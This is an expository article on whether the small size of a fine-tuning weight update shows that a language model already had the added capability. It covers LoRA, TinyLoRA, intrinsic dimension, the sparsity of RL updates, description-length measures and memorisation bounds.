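# Does the Size of a Weight Update Limit the Capability That Fine-Tuning Adds?

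## What is inferred from a small weight update?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a first, much larger round of training. In large language models, a tiny change to the weights often yields a big gain. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a model of more than seven billion parameters, and came within 5% of the score that full fine-tuning reaches on school mathematics problems. Many readers conclude from results like this that the model must already have had the ability to do mathematics, because that ability could not fit into 26 bytes. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what it means for a model to have an ability.

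### Base models, fine-tuning and weight updates

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, most of which sit in large matrices. In pretraining, developers adjust all the weights so that the model predicts enormous quantities of text well. The base model is the model before the fine-tune in question. It may come straight from pretraining, or it may already have gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. In the second case, a capability that the base model already had may have come from instruction tuning. The 13-number result started from an instruction-tuned model.

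Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and what remains is the weight update.

Studies in this literature commonly produce updates by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a question x with an example answer y, it minimises the sum over the answer's tokens of −log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), which raises the probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it. In RL, the model samples its own answers instead, a reward function scores them (in mathematics, often 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

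Either method can change every weight, but low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each weight matrix W₀ and train an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The update's rank, which is the number of independent directions in it, can be at most r. In a rank-one update, every row is a multiple of a single row. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one update to it takes 24,576 trained numbers. The cap applies only to the update, and *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes that W₀ + BA may still have full rank.

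The remaining term, capability, causes much of the confusion when it is used loosely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by its possible inputs, a probability for each, its possible outputs, and a function that scores an output against its input. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. On this approach, a model has a capability if it reaches a stated score on a stated task. The definition should also set a limit on computation, because without one, a short program that tries every possible proof in turn would count as able to find any proof that exists. With a limit, a model that solves a problem once in two hundred tries has the capability if the limit allows several hundred tries and a way to check them, but not if it allows only one try.

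### The argument, step by step

Written out, the inference from a small update runs as follows.

1. The weight update holds few bits. Someone who already has the base model could rebuild the fine-tuned one from a short message.
2. The capability needs many bits. Any program that reached the same score without a trained model to draw on would be far longer than that message.
3. An update cannot supply more information than it holds.
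4. So the rest of what the capability needs was already in the base model.

Step 1 depends on how one counts, and step 2 depends on a quantity that nobody can compute exactly. Both are arguable in particular cases, but the argument's biggest unnoticed assumption comes from the word "in" at step 4.

A model trained on the rules of chess and a hundred thousand game records may have stored information about openings and endgames in its weights. A programmer could then build a chess player with a much shorter message by starting from the model than by starting from nothing, even if the model itself still proposes illegal moves. Another model might have usable parts, in that its layers already compute where each piece stands and which moves are legal, but nothing connects those computations to choosing a good move. A third might have pre-existing competence, so that given the game so far in a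 suitable format, it names a strong move on its first attempt seven times in ten.

People describe all three models by saying that chess was "in there". Steps 1 to 3 concern quantities of information, so they can support at most a conclusion about stored information at step 4. Claiming that the model contained usable parts requires evidence from inside the network or an experiment that isolates those parts. To claim that it was already competent, one needs to see the base model do the task, with the prompt and the number of attempts recorded. A small update may make either claim more plausible, but it does not prove either one.

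The same ambiguity affects the usual distinction between elicitation, which is fine-tuning that brings out a capability the base model has, and teaching, which is fine-tuning that builds one it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give a toy model of elicitation in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A learner considers m equally likely rules for a task, and one well-chosen example eliminates all but the right one. The example therefore resolves log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, which is three bits if there are eight rules. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single demonstration shows which reply is correct for the task. They suggest that a pretrained model "contains" a capability, in this sense, if the correct rule is among a small set that it already has available.

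If the base model already has a short list of working rules, a very small update will be enough. It is harder to infer from a small update that the base model has such a list, because the toy model assumes the list from the start.

### Where the idea came from

Counting how few numbers a solution needs is older than large language models. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with the puzzle of choosing 1,000 numbers, in ten groups of a hundred, so that the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can change and still be a solution, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10.

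The intrinsic dimension of a real network can't be calculated directly, so "Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" estimates it by experiment. The method fixes random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, then trains only a list z of d numbers, with the network's weights set to θ₀ + Pz. It increases d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way. A network of 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits needed about 750 trained numbers. Controlling a simulated walking humanoid needed 700, playing the video game Pong needed 6,000, and balancing an inverted pendulum needed four.

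These networks started from random weights, with no pretraining. The four numbers that produced the pendulum controller can't plausibly have brought out something already in the random network. The natural explanation is that step 2 fails, because balancing a pole is an easy problem and a good solution has a short description. A small update is therefore compatible with a base network that had none of the capability, provided the task is simple enough. The inference works only if step 2 holds for the task in question. It presumably does for school mathematics, but that needs a separate argument.

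Li and colleagues also claimed that d gives an upper bound on the description length of a solution, the number of bits in the shortest message that conveys it. They could not say how tight the bound was, but one of their own experiments suggests that it can be very loose. They trained a network to memorise random labels for 50,000 digit images, which took 190,000 trained numbers, or 3.8 per label. At 32 bits per number, that is about 122 bits per label, whereas a random choice among ten digits carries only about 3.3 bits. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that a value obtained by gradient training varies with the chosen tolerance and with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so it is not the intrinsic dimension itself.

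In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) ran the same experiment with a pretrained language model instead of a random starting point. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 on a larger set of paired questions. The threshold is 90% of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. If full fine-tuning gives 85%, the threshold is 76.5%, and random guessing gets 50% in a two-way task with balanced answers. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

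A more telling result came from pretraining a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeating the measurement on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The required number, d, fell steadily as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the data of those tasks. They set the target at each checkpoint from that checkpoint's own full fine-tune, so the fall does not come from an easier target. Because the tasks stay fixed while the base model changes, this is good evidence that the base model contributes something the update would otherwise have to provide. They interpreted d as the description length of the task given the pretrained model, and pretraining as learning to compress language tasks. This interpretation concerns stored information and leaves open whether RoBERTa could recognise a paraphrase before fine-tuning.

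Building on both papers, Hu and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning needs few dimensions, the update to each matrix might have a low "intrinsic rank". They tested this with GPT-3 on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, and on MultiNLI, where it judges how one sentence bears logically on another. Rank-one updates to two matrices per layer reached 73.4% accuracy on WikiSQL and 91.3% on MultiNLI. Rank-64 updates were not measurably better, at 73.5% and 91.4%.

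Even a rank-one update is fairly large in absolute terms, with 4.7 million trained numbers across GPT-3's 96 layers. The LoRA paper also cautions against expecting such a low rank to work for every task. Its counterexample is a task in a language other than the one used in pretraining, where, according to the paper, retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compared a rank-four update in one layer of GPT-3 with the original weight matrix. Along the update's directions, the update had a magnitude of 6.91 and the original matrix had a magnitude of 0.32. Along random directions, the original matrix's magnitude was 0.02. The paper concluded that the update may amplify, by a factor of about 21, features that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized". The comparison with random directions shows that the update's directions are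 not arbitrary. But the whole original matrix had a magnitude of 61.95, and amplifying something so faint twentyfold is hard to distinguish from adding something new.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of the idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". They proposed that alignment, meaning the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant, teaches it only which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 test prompts. The workers judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and usually preferred them to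 those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

That experiment limited the amount of data but not the size of the weight update, and it measured human preference among answers to everyday requests rather than scores on hard problems. The inference is clearest in a smaller follow-up. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues to the training set, the share of excellent turns in conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They took such a large gain from so few examples as support for the view that pretraining had supplied the ability. They also found that the model could already hold a conversation of sorts without any dialogue examples, which is more direct evidence and does not depend on the intervention being small.

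Later writers have stretched the hypothesis, treating several kinds of smallness as evidence that adaptation is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort these arguments into three groups: those that point to few training examples, to few changed parameters, or to no changed parameters at all when a well-designed prompt is enough. They also observe that the original hypothesis did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and they propose a definition in terms of program length. The vagueness also leaves room for some critics to take the hypothesis to predict that performance should level off after very little fine-tuning, and then show that on many tasks it keeps improving well beyond that point. The main dispute is over reasoning, which *LIMA* said little about. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) grants that much of what alignment changes is style, but argues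 that reasoning abilities may not be so superficial.

### Why the answer matters

Donoway and colleagues explain why it matters in practice whether a capability is latent or has to be taught. A little data and computation may be enough to bring out a latent capability, possibly even for people with few resources, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and easier to predict. Anyone who wants to know what a released model could be made to do therefore needs to know which case applies. Simply asking the base model to do the task may not reveal this, because the score can be the same whether the capability is latent or absent.

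Hu and colleagues report that the base GPT-3 model, with six worked examples in its prompt, scored 40.6% on MultiNLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. A rank-one update raised the same model's score to 91.3%. An evaluator with only the first figure would have concluded that the model lacked the capability. The model may have been competent already but poorly prompted, or it may have had most of the parts and learned the rest from the training data. The two figures fit both explanations about equally well, so they don't establish that the capability was there from the start. Testing a wider range of prompts, or sampling many answers to each question, would have done more to distinguish these explanations than another measurement of the update.

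## How is the size of an update measured?

Step 1 of the argument concerns an update's description length in bits, but papers on fine-tuning seldom report this. They usually give the update's rank, the number of parameters trained, the share of weights that changed, or a norm, which measures how far the weights moved. Including description length, these five measures can give vastly different sizes for the same update.

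Two invented updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix can be compared by their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The uniform update adds 0.001 to every weight. The diagonal update adds 0.001 only to the weights on the main diagonal.

| Measure | Uniform update | Diagonal update |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 4,096 |
| Weights changed | 16.8 million (all) | 4,096 (0.02%) |
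| Norm | 4.1 | 0.064 |
| Parameters trained | 1 to 16.8 million | 1 to 16.8 million |
| Description length | one short sentence | one short sentence |

The uniform update has the lowest rank an update can have, and the diagonal update has the highest. But the uniform update is the larger of the two when measured by the number of changed weights or by the norm. The number of trained parameters depends on how the update was trained. It is 16.8 million if the whole matrix is trained freely, and one if the pattern is fixed in advance and only its strength is trained. Only description length bears directly on step 1, and both updates have very short descriptions.

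### From rank one to 13 numbers

In the notation of Morris and colleagues, LoRA's formula is W' = W + AB. At rank one, a matrix with d rows and k columns needs d + k trained numbers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts about 3 million of these across all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. At 16 bits each, even a rank-one update takes 48 million bits, or six megabytes, which is enough to store about a million words of plain text.

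The file size probably overstates how much such an update can usefully hold. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, the update would hold 6 million bits rather than 48 million. Their RL experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 sampled answers each. If each right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits, which is still far less than the update could hold.

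Plain LoRA cannot go below d + k numbers per matrix. TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13-number result, gets below it by taking its directions from the base model. Any matrix W splits into rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, keeps the r strongest pieces, with the output directions in a matrix U, the strengths in Σ and the input directions in V. It freezes all three and trains a small r by r matrix R between them:

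W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

R controls how much of each input direction goes to each output direction. This needs at least one trained number per matrix. Morris and colleagues then replace R with a weighted sum of random matrices:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights v₁ to vᵤ. In the main experiments r is 2, so each P contains four numbers. Several of the model's matrices can share the same set of weights. If all of them do and u is 1, training adjusts only one number for the entire model.

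The Qwen model in the 13-number experiment has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, or 196 in all, so about 15 matrices share each trained number. Changing one of these numbers rescales a fixed pattern, UΣPVᵀ, in all of the matrices that share it. The singular vectors of a trained network and the resulting pattern contain hardly any exact zeros, so nearly every weight in those matrices changes. The 196 matrices hold most of the model's 7.6 billion weights, so thirteen numbers, or 208 bits, can change billions of weights. The update to each matrix can have rank two, higher than a rank-one LoRA update, although the trained numbers take up about 230,000 times fewer bits.

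All the detail in those billions of changes comes from the base model's singular vectors and a random number generator. Rebuilding the fine-tuned model would require both the 208 bits and the procedure for turning them into weight changes, but that procedure is the same for any task.

Numerical precision complicates the conversion from parameters to bits. When Morris and colleagues compared updates of equal size in bytes, those using 32-bit numbers worked better than those using 16-bit numbers, even though they had half as many parameters.

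### Sparse updates that are not low-rank

TinyLoRA changes nearly all the weights along very few directions, whereas ordinary RL, which leaves every weight free to move, tends to change a minority of the weights along nearly all possible directions. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL, and counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of the weights were unchanged. The RL changes were scattered through nearly all the matrices, and in the four models whose ranks the paper lists, the updates averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank.

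The share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on correct answers it had sampled itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

A sparse update can still need a long description, because the description has to specify which weights changed. If a fifth of seven billion weights change in no particular pattern, identifying them takes about 0.72 bits per weight, or five billion bits, not counting their new values. Real updates have some pattern, which a good compressor could exploit. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) built compressed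 patches for a model of that size. A patch for one training step still took about 140 megabytes, or 1.1 billion bits, although only about 1% of the weights had changed.

### What counts as a changed weight?

The 1% figure depends on the number format. Models usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, while the training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's value to survive rounding to bfloat16. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the bfloat16 value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. They found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, the signal to move, at each step, even though about 99% of the bfloat16 values did not change.

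*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same gap in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. More than 99.4% of its 32-bit weights changed at each step, but after conversion to fp16, another 16-bit format, only 2.4% did, and even fewer did in bfloat16. The reported share of changed weights therefore depends on the number format.

Those figures are for single steps, and small changes add up over a run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grew as RL went on. To compare whole runs, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed threshold of 0.00001 with one that scales with the weight. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.0005 are about 0.000004 apart, so a weight of that size could move two values away and still count as unchanged under the fixed threshold. Using the scaled threshold and including newer models, the paper found 36% to 92% of weights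 unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

The contrast between RL and SFT therefore still holds, but the exact percentages are a poor measure of how much a model learned. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They attribute only part of the sparsity to rounding. Separate RL runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms, changed more of the same weights than chance would predict, which suggests that the base model's structure partly determines where the larger changes occur.

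There is also evidence that training doesn't need to change the weights that appear unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models matched or beat the originals on every test, and more than 90% of their weights were the same as in the original runs. Rounding may explain why so many weights look unchanged, but that doesn't mean training needed to change them.

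### Nominal rank and stable rank

Rank has a similar weakness, because it counts every direction in which the update is not zero, however small the change. If someone adds a rank-one update to a matrix and then rounds each weight to bfloat16, the rounding errors will differ from weight to weight, so the difference between the old and new matrices will usually have a rank far above one. Rounding could account for some of the near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Their measurement also does not show that RL requires all those directions, since Thinking Machines found that rank-one LoRA could match full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics problems.

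Stable rank gives less weight to faint directions. It is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ₂ the next largest, and so on. If an update has one singular value of 10 and seven of 1, its rank is 8, but its stable rank is only 107/100, or 1.07, because one direction is much larger than the others.

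LoRA updates often have only a few directions that matter. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks, raising the permitted rank from one to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the permitted rank and stayed within a narrow range. An update reported as "rank 64" may therefore have a much lower stable rank, because 64 is a limit set by the experimenter and training need not make full use of it.

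### How far the weights move

The norm of an update measures how far the weights moved, but not how many of them moved or how complicated the pattern was. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on this distance for a sufficiently small RL step. If the step changes the model's output probabilities by at most K, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), then its norm is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is a lower limit on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights along the directions of the step. So if the outputs barely change and are sensitive enough to the weights, the weights can't have moved far.

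This limit on distance does not limit how much information an update can hold. A long message could be stored in the last few digits of a 32-bit model's weights and barely affect the norm or the model's behaviour. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues rotated and rearranged some matrices inside a Qwen model so that the changes cancelled out and the network computed the same function as before. Such an edit can have a large norm although the model has learned nothing. When they then ran RL on the altered model, the changed weights in the rotated layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run only as often as chance would predict, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers. Which individual weights change therefore depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the network.

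### One bit per weight

Some researchers have measured updates in bits directly, by compressing them after training. The best-known example, *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the sign of each difference. Every weight in a matrix then moves up or down by the same amount, α, which starts as the average size of the changes in that matrix. A short calibration adjusts the α values so that the compressed model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text. Apart from one α per matrix, the compressed update takes one bit per weight instead of 16.

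Llama 2-7B scored 13.57% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its chat version scored 22.74%. With the compressed update, the score was 20.24%, so removing 15 of every 16 bits lost about a quarter of the improvement. The loss was smaller on the other two tests listed separately for this model, which measure truthfulness and conversation.

Liu and colleagues also tried to compress the same update by keeping only its 128 strongest directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes 2 × 4,096 × 128 numbers at 16 bits each, or 16.8 million bits, the same as storing one bit per weight. The model scored 17.82% on GSM8K, and calibration lowered this to 11.83%, below the base model's score. Storing one bit for every weight preserved more of the gain than using the same number of bits to store the strongest directions precisely.

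Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the size of an update with the size of the data used for fine-tuning. The smallest model in their experiments, SmolLM3, has about three billion weights, so an update at one bit per weight takes up about three billion bits. Their largest fine-tuning dataset takes up about 30 million bits. Instead of sending the update, one could send the dataset and a short training script, and the recipient could repeat the fine-tune on the base model. If the script fixes every random choice and the computation is exactly repeatable, the recipient gets the same fine-tuned model from a message about a hundred times shorter than the update.

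By their own figures, one-bit results overstate the information that fine-tuning adds, although they write that the results "understate" it. If 30 million bits of data and a script are enough to reproduce the update, its description length can't be three billion bits, and delta compression overstates it a hundredfold. The comparison is hypothetical, since Liu and colleagues compressed other models, some of which may have been trained on far more data. The reasoning still holds for any repeatable fine-tune whose dataset has fewer bits than the model has weights.

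### Why a measured size is only an upper limit

The dataset is not necessarily the shortest message either. A few of its examples, a prompt, or a handful of numbers in a well-chosen construction might work nearly as well. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but a shorter program may always remain undiscovered. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and found that the best approach depended on length. Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, compressed training data gave those of intermediate length, and trained adapters gave the longest.

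Failing to reach the score with a small update does not prove that a larger one is needed, because training may have missed a small update that works. Awofeso and colleagues note that LoRA at full rank could represent any update that full fine-tuning finds, but often fails to get close to those updates.

A large measured size is therefore weak evidence that a task needs a large update. At 16 bits per weight, full fine-tuning of the 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model rewrites 122 billion bits, yet the 208-bit update scored nearly as well. A small measured size is more informative, because the smallest update that works for a given base model and recipe can't be larger than one already shown to work.

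## What can a small update not add?

The description length of a weight update limits how many different fine-tuned models are possible. If a fixed procedure turns a b-bit message into weight changes for a fixed base model, it can produce at most 2ᵇ different fine-tuned models, because only 2ᵇ different messages exist. This limit holds no matter how many weights the procedure changes.

### Counting the possible updates

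Suppose someone invents 1,000 names, draws a random eight-digit number for each, and wants a fine-tuned model to give the right number for every name. Each number has 100 million possible values, so specifying one takes log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6 bits, and specifying all 1,000 takes about 26,600. The 13-parameter update of Morris and colleagues has 208 bits, which is enough for seven of the eight-digit numbers (186 bits) but not eight (about 213). Even with a perfect procedure, the 2²⁰⁸ possible updates could cover only about one in 24 of the possible lists of eight such numbers. A larger base model would not help, because its training ended before anyone drew the numbers.

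The limit applies only to content that has no shorter description. The first 8,000 digits of π are as long as the list of 1,000 numbers, but a short program can compute them. If the base model had memorised the list in pretraining, a few bits might be enough to make it recite the numbers. If a 208-bit update produced all 1,000 numbers, nearly all of that information must already have been in the base model. The argument from a small update is sound for the list because the numbers were drawn at random, which guarantees step 2, that the capability needs many bits. School mathematics has no comparable guarantee that step 2 holds.

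Two of the researchers behind the 13-number result had earlier helped to prove a general version. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model is trained on independent examples, the amounts it memorises about each one can't add up to more than the model's entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which model the training produced. If the base model and the procedure are fixed, a b-bit update has an entropy of at most b bits. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a related bound for networks trained on lists of facts. This bound allows for mistakes, so a model that recalls the facts less accurately needs fewer bits.

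In all these versions, any choice someone makes to suit the data counts towards b. If an experimenter tries 1,000 sets of TinyLoRA's random matrices and keeps the one that works best, that choice can add as many as ten bits to the message.

### How much a small update can overfit

The same count limits overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Start with a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the n training examples, and assume that the examples are independent draws from the task. The model's true accuracy is its expected accuracy on new examples from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its accuracy on the n examples exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more is at most

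exp(−2nε²)

Training, however, chooses among 2ᵇ models after seeing the examples, and a larger pool makes it more likely that some model does well by luck. The probability that at least one of them exceeds its true accuracy by ε is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2ᵇ · exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

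So, with probability at least 1 − δ, training accuracy is at most ε above true accuracy for all 2ᵇ models, including the one that training selects.

The 13-number update has b = 208, and GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 144.2 + 3.0, the denominator is 15,000, and ε is 0.099. Training accuracy can therefore exceed true accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. A two-sided version of the bound gives almost the same limit for a gap in either direction. A measured test score also has sampling error, about 1.5 percentage points either way at 91% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

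The bound loosens quickly as updates grow. For the same 7,500 problems, it allows a gap of 27 points with 100 trained numbers of 16 bits each, and 86 points with 1,000. For a rank-one LoRA update of 48 million bits, the formula gives a gap far above 100 points, so it rules out no possible gap. Larger updates may still generalise well, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

Both assumptions can fail in practice. The procedure that turns bits into models includes the base model, so the base model must not depend on the training examples either. The 13-number experiment used the Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining data is known to improve its mathematics. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for their first RL experiments for this reason. If Qwen2.5's pretraining data included GSM8K's training problems or close variants of them, the bound would not apply as it stands. The training examples are not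 independent when a dataset contains many versions of the same problem. MetaMathQA has 395,000 question-answer pairs, but they were rewritten from a much smaller number of problems, so n is far below 395,000.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound does not limit how much an update can improve on the base model. A one-bit update could select between a base model that scores 0% and another model that scores 100%, and both could satisfy the bound. The bound does support the conclusion that a 208-bit update with a high training score has not simply memorised the training answers. The skill is real, but it could have come from the base model or from a short solution to the task that training found.

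### How many bits does a parameter store?

The figure of two bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cite comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models similar to GPT-2 from random weights on fictional biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the data held. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and described them in short English texts. Excluding the name, each person's details contain about 47.6 bits. They used the loss on the facts alone to calculate how many bits each model must have stored. After training on each fact 1,000 times, models across a wide range of sizes could store about two bits per parameter, compared with about one bit after 100 times. Rounding the weights to eight bits did not reduce storage, but rounding them to four reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With further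 training, the models could also answer questions about these people, so they had not just memorised strings of words.

Morris and colleagues measured how much models can store by training them on random tokens instead of language. Each training sequence consists of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. The sequences have no patterns to learn, so if a trained model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

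The biographies may give a lower figure partly because the models also had to learn to write English sentences. Neither figure is a ceiling, because gradient training may miss a better way to use the weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on a different family of transformers and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Useless training data can also reduce storage. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact. Starting each useful text with a special marker reduced the drop to a factor of two.

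At two bits each, 13 trained numbers would store 26 bits, slightly too few for an eight-digit number. But the measured averages come from whole networks and may not hold for a few numbers shared by many matrices, so 208 bits remains the safe limit.

### Storage in a LoRA adapter

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-token test to LoRA adapters, the matrices that LoRA trains. On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained number, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40, and a rank-one adapter stored 2.39. Rank-one adapters on two larger Qwen2.5 models stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per trained number, and these figures were still rising when training stopped.

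Adapters also stored more information on the MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, than on the attention layers, which move information between positions. With about 37,000 trained numbers in each case, the MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per number and the attention adapters stored 2.03.

An adapter can store information without pretrained features. Tan and colleagues also attached a rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per trained number, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained network, because the random network's outputs were too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%. When they added one more trained number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per number on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

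So pretraining did not increase how much random content the adapter could store. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, pretraining steadily reduced the number of trained parameters that real language tasks needed. Together, the two results suggest that pretraining makes smaller updates sufficient only when the task has something in common with what the base model learned.

These measurements also show that an update of very low rank can add a great deal of information that the base model never had. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model of seven billion weights has about 40 million trained parameters. At two bits each, it could store 80 million bits, enough for three million random eight-digit numbers.

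### Teaching new facts

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested this with real facts. They wrote questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and kept those that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B never answered correctly under a range of prompts. A rank-one update to three matrices in each layer, about 1.8 million trained numbers, was enough to teach the model all of a set of 500 facts and 98% of a set of 3,000. But in almost all runs, the training worsened the model's answers to more of the other questions than it improved. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, also fell as the number of new facts grew.

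The base model's pretraining data might have included some of these facts, even if the model could not recall them. Invented data avoids this problem. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a fictional phone book and false statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", that contradict what the model had learned. They trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of this material. The adapters learned it, but at any given rank, recall fell as the amount of material grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks.

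The adapters probably failed because of how they were trained, not because they reached the counting limit. If a rank-two adapter covers every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, it has about six million trained numbers, which could store 12 million bits at two bits each. The 20,000 tokens would carry only 340,000 bits, even if each were picked at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, provide direct evidence for this explanation. They measured how far training reduces the average loss per token (ΔL) on a text that the model has to memorise, for different ranks r and text lengths ℓ, and fitted the formula

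ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

where C, α, β and b are constants. The fit was very close (R² above 0.98), even for texts made entirely of random tokens, although they left out runs in which the model had nearly finished memorising the text. But a low average loss does not guarantee that the model can recite the text. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the right token is certain to win only when its probability exceeds one half, and one wrong token can derail everything after it.

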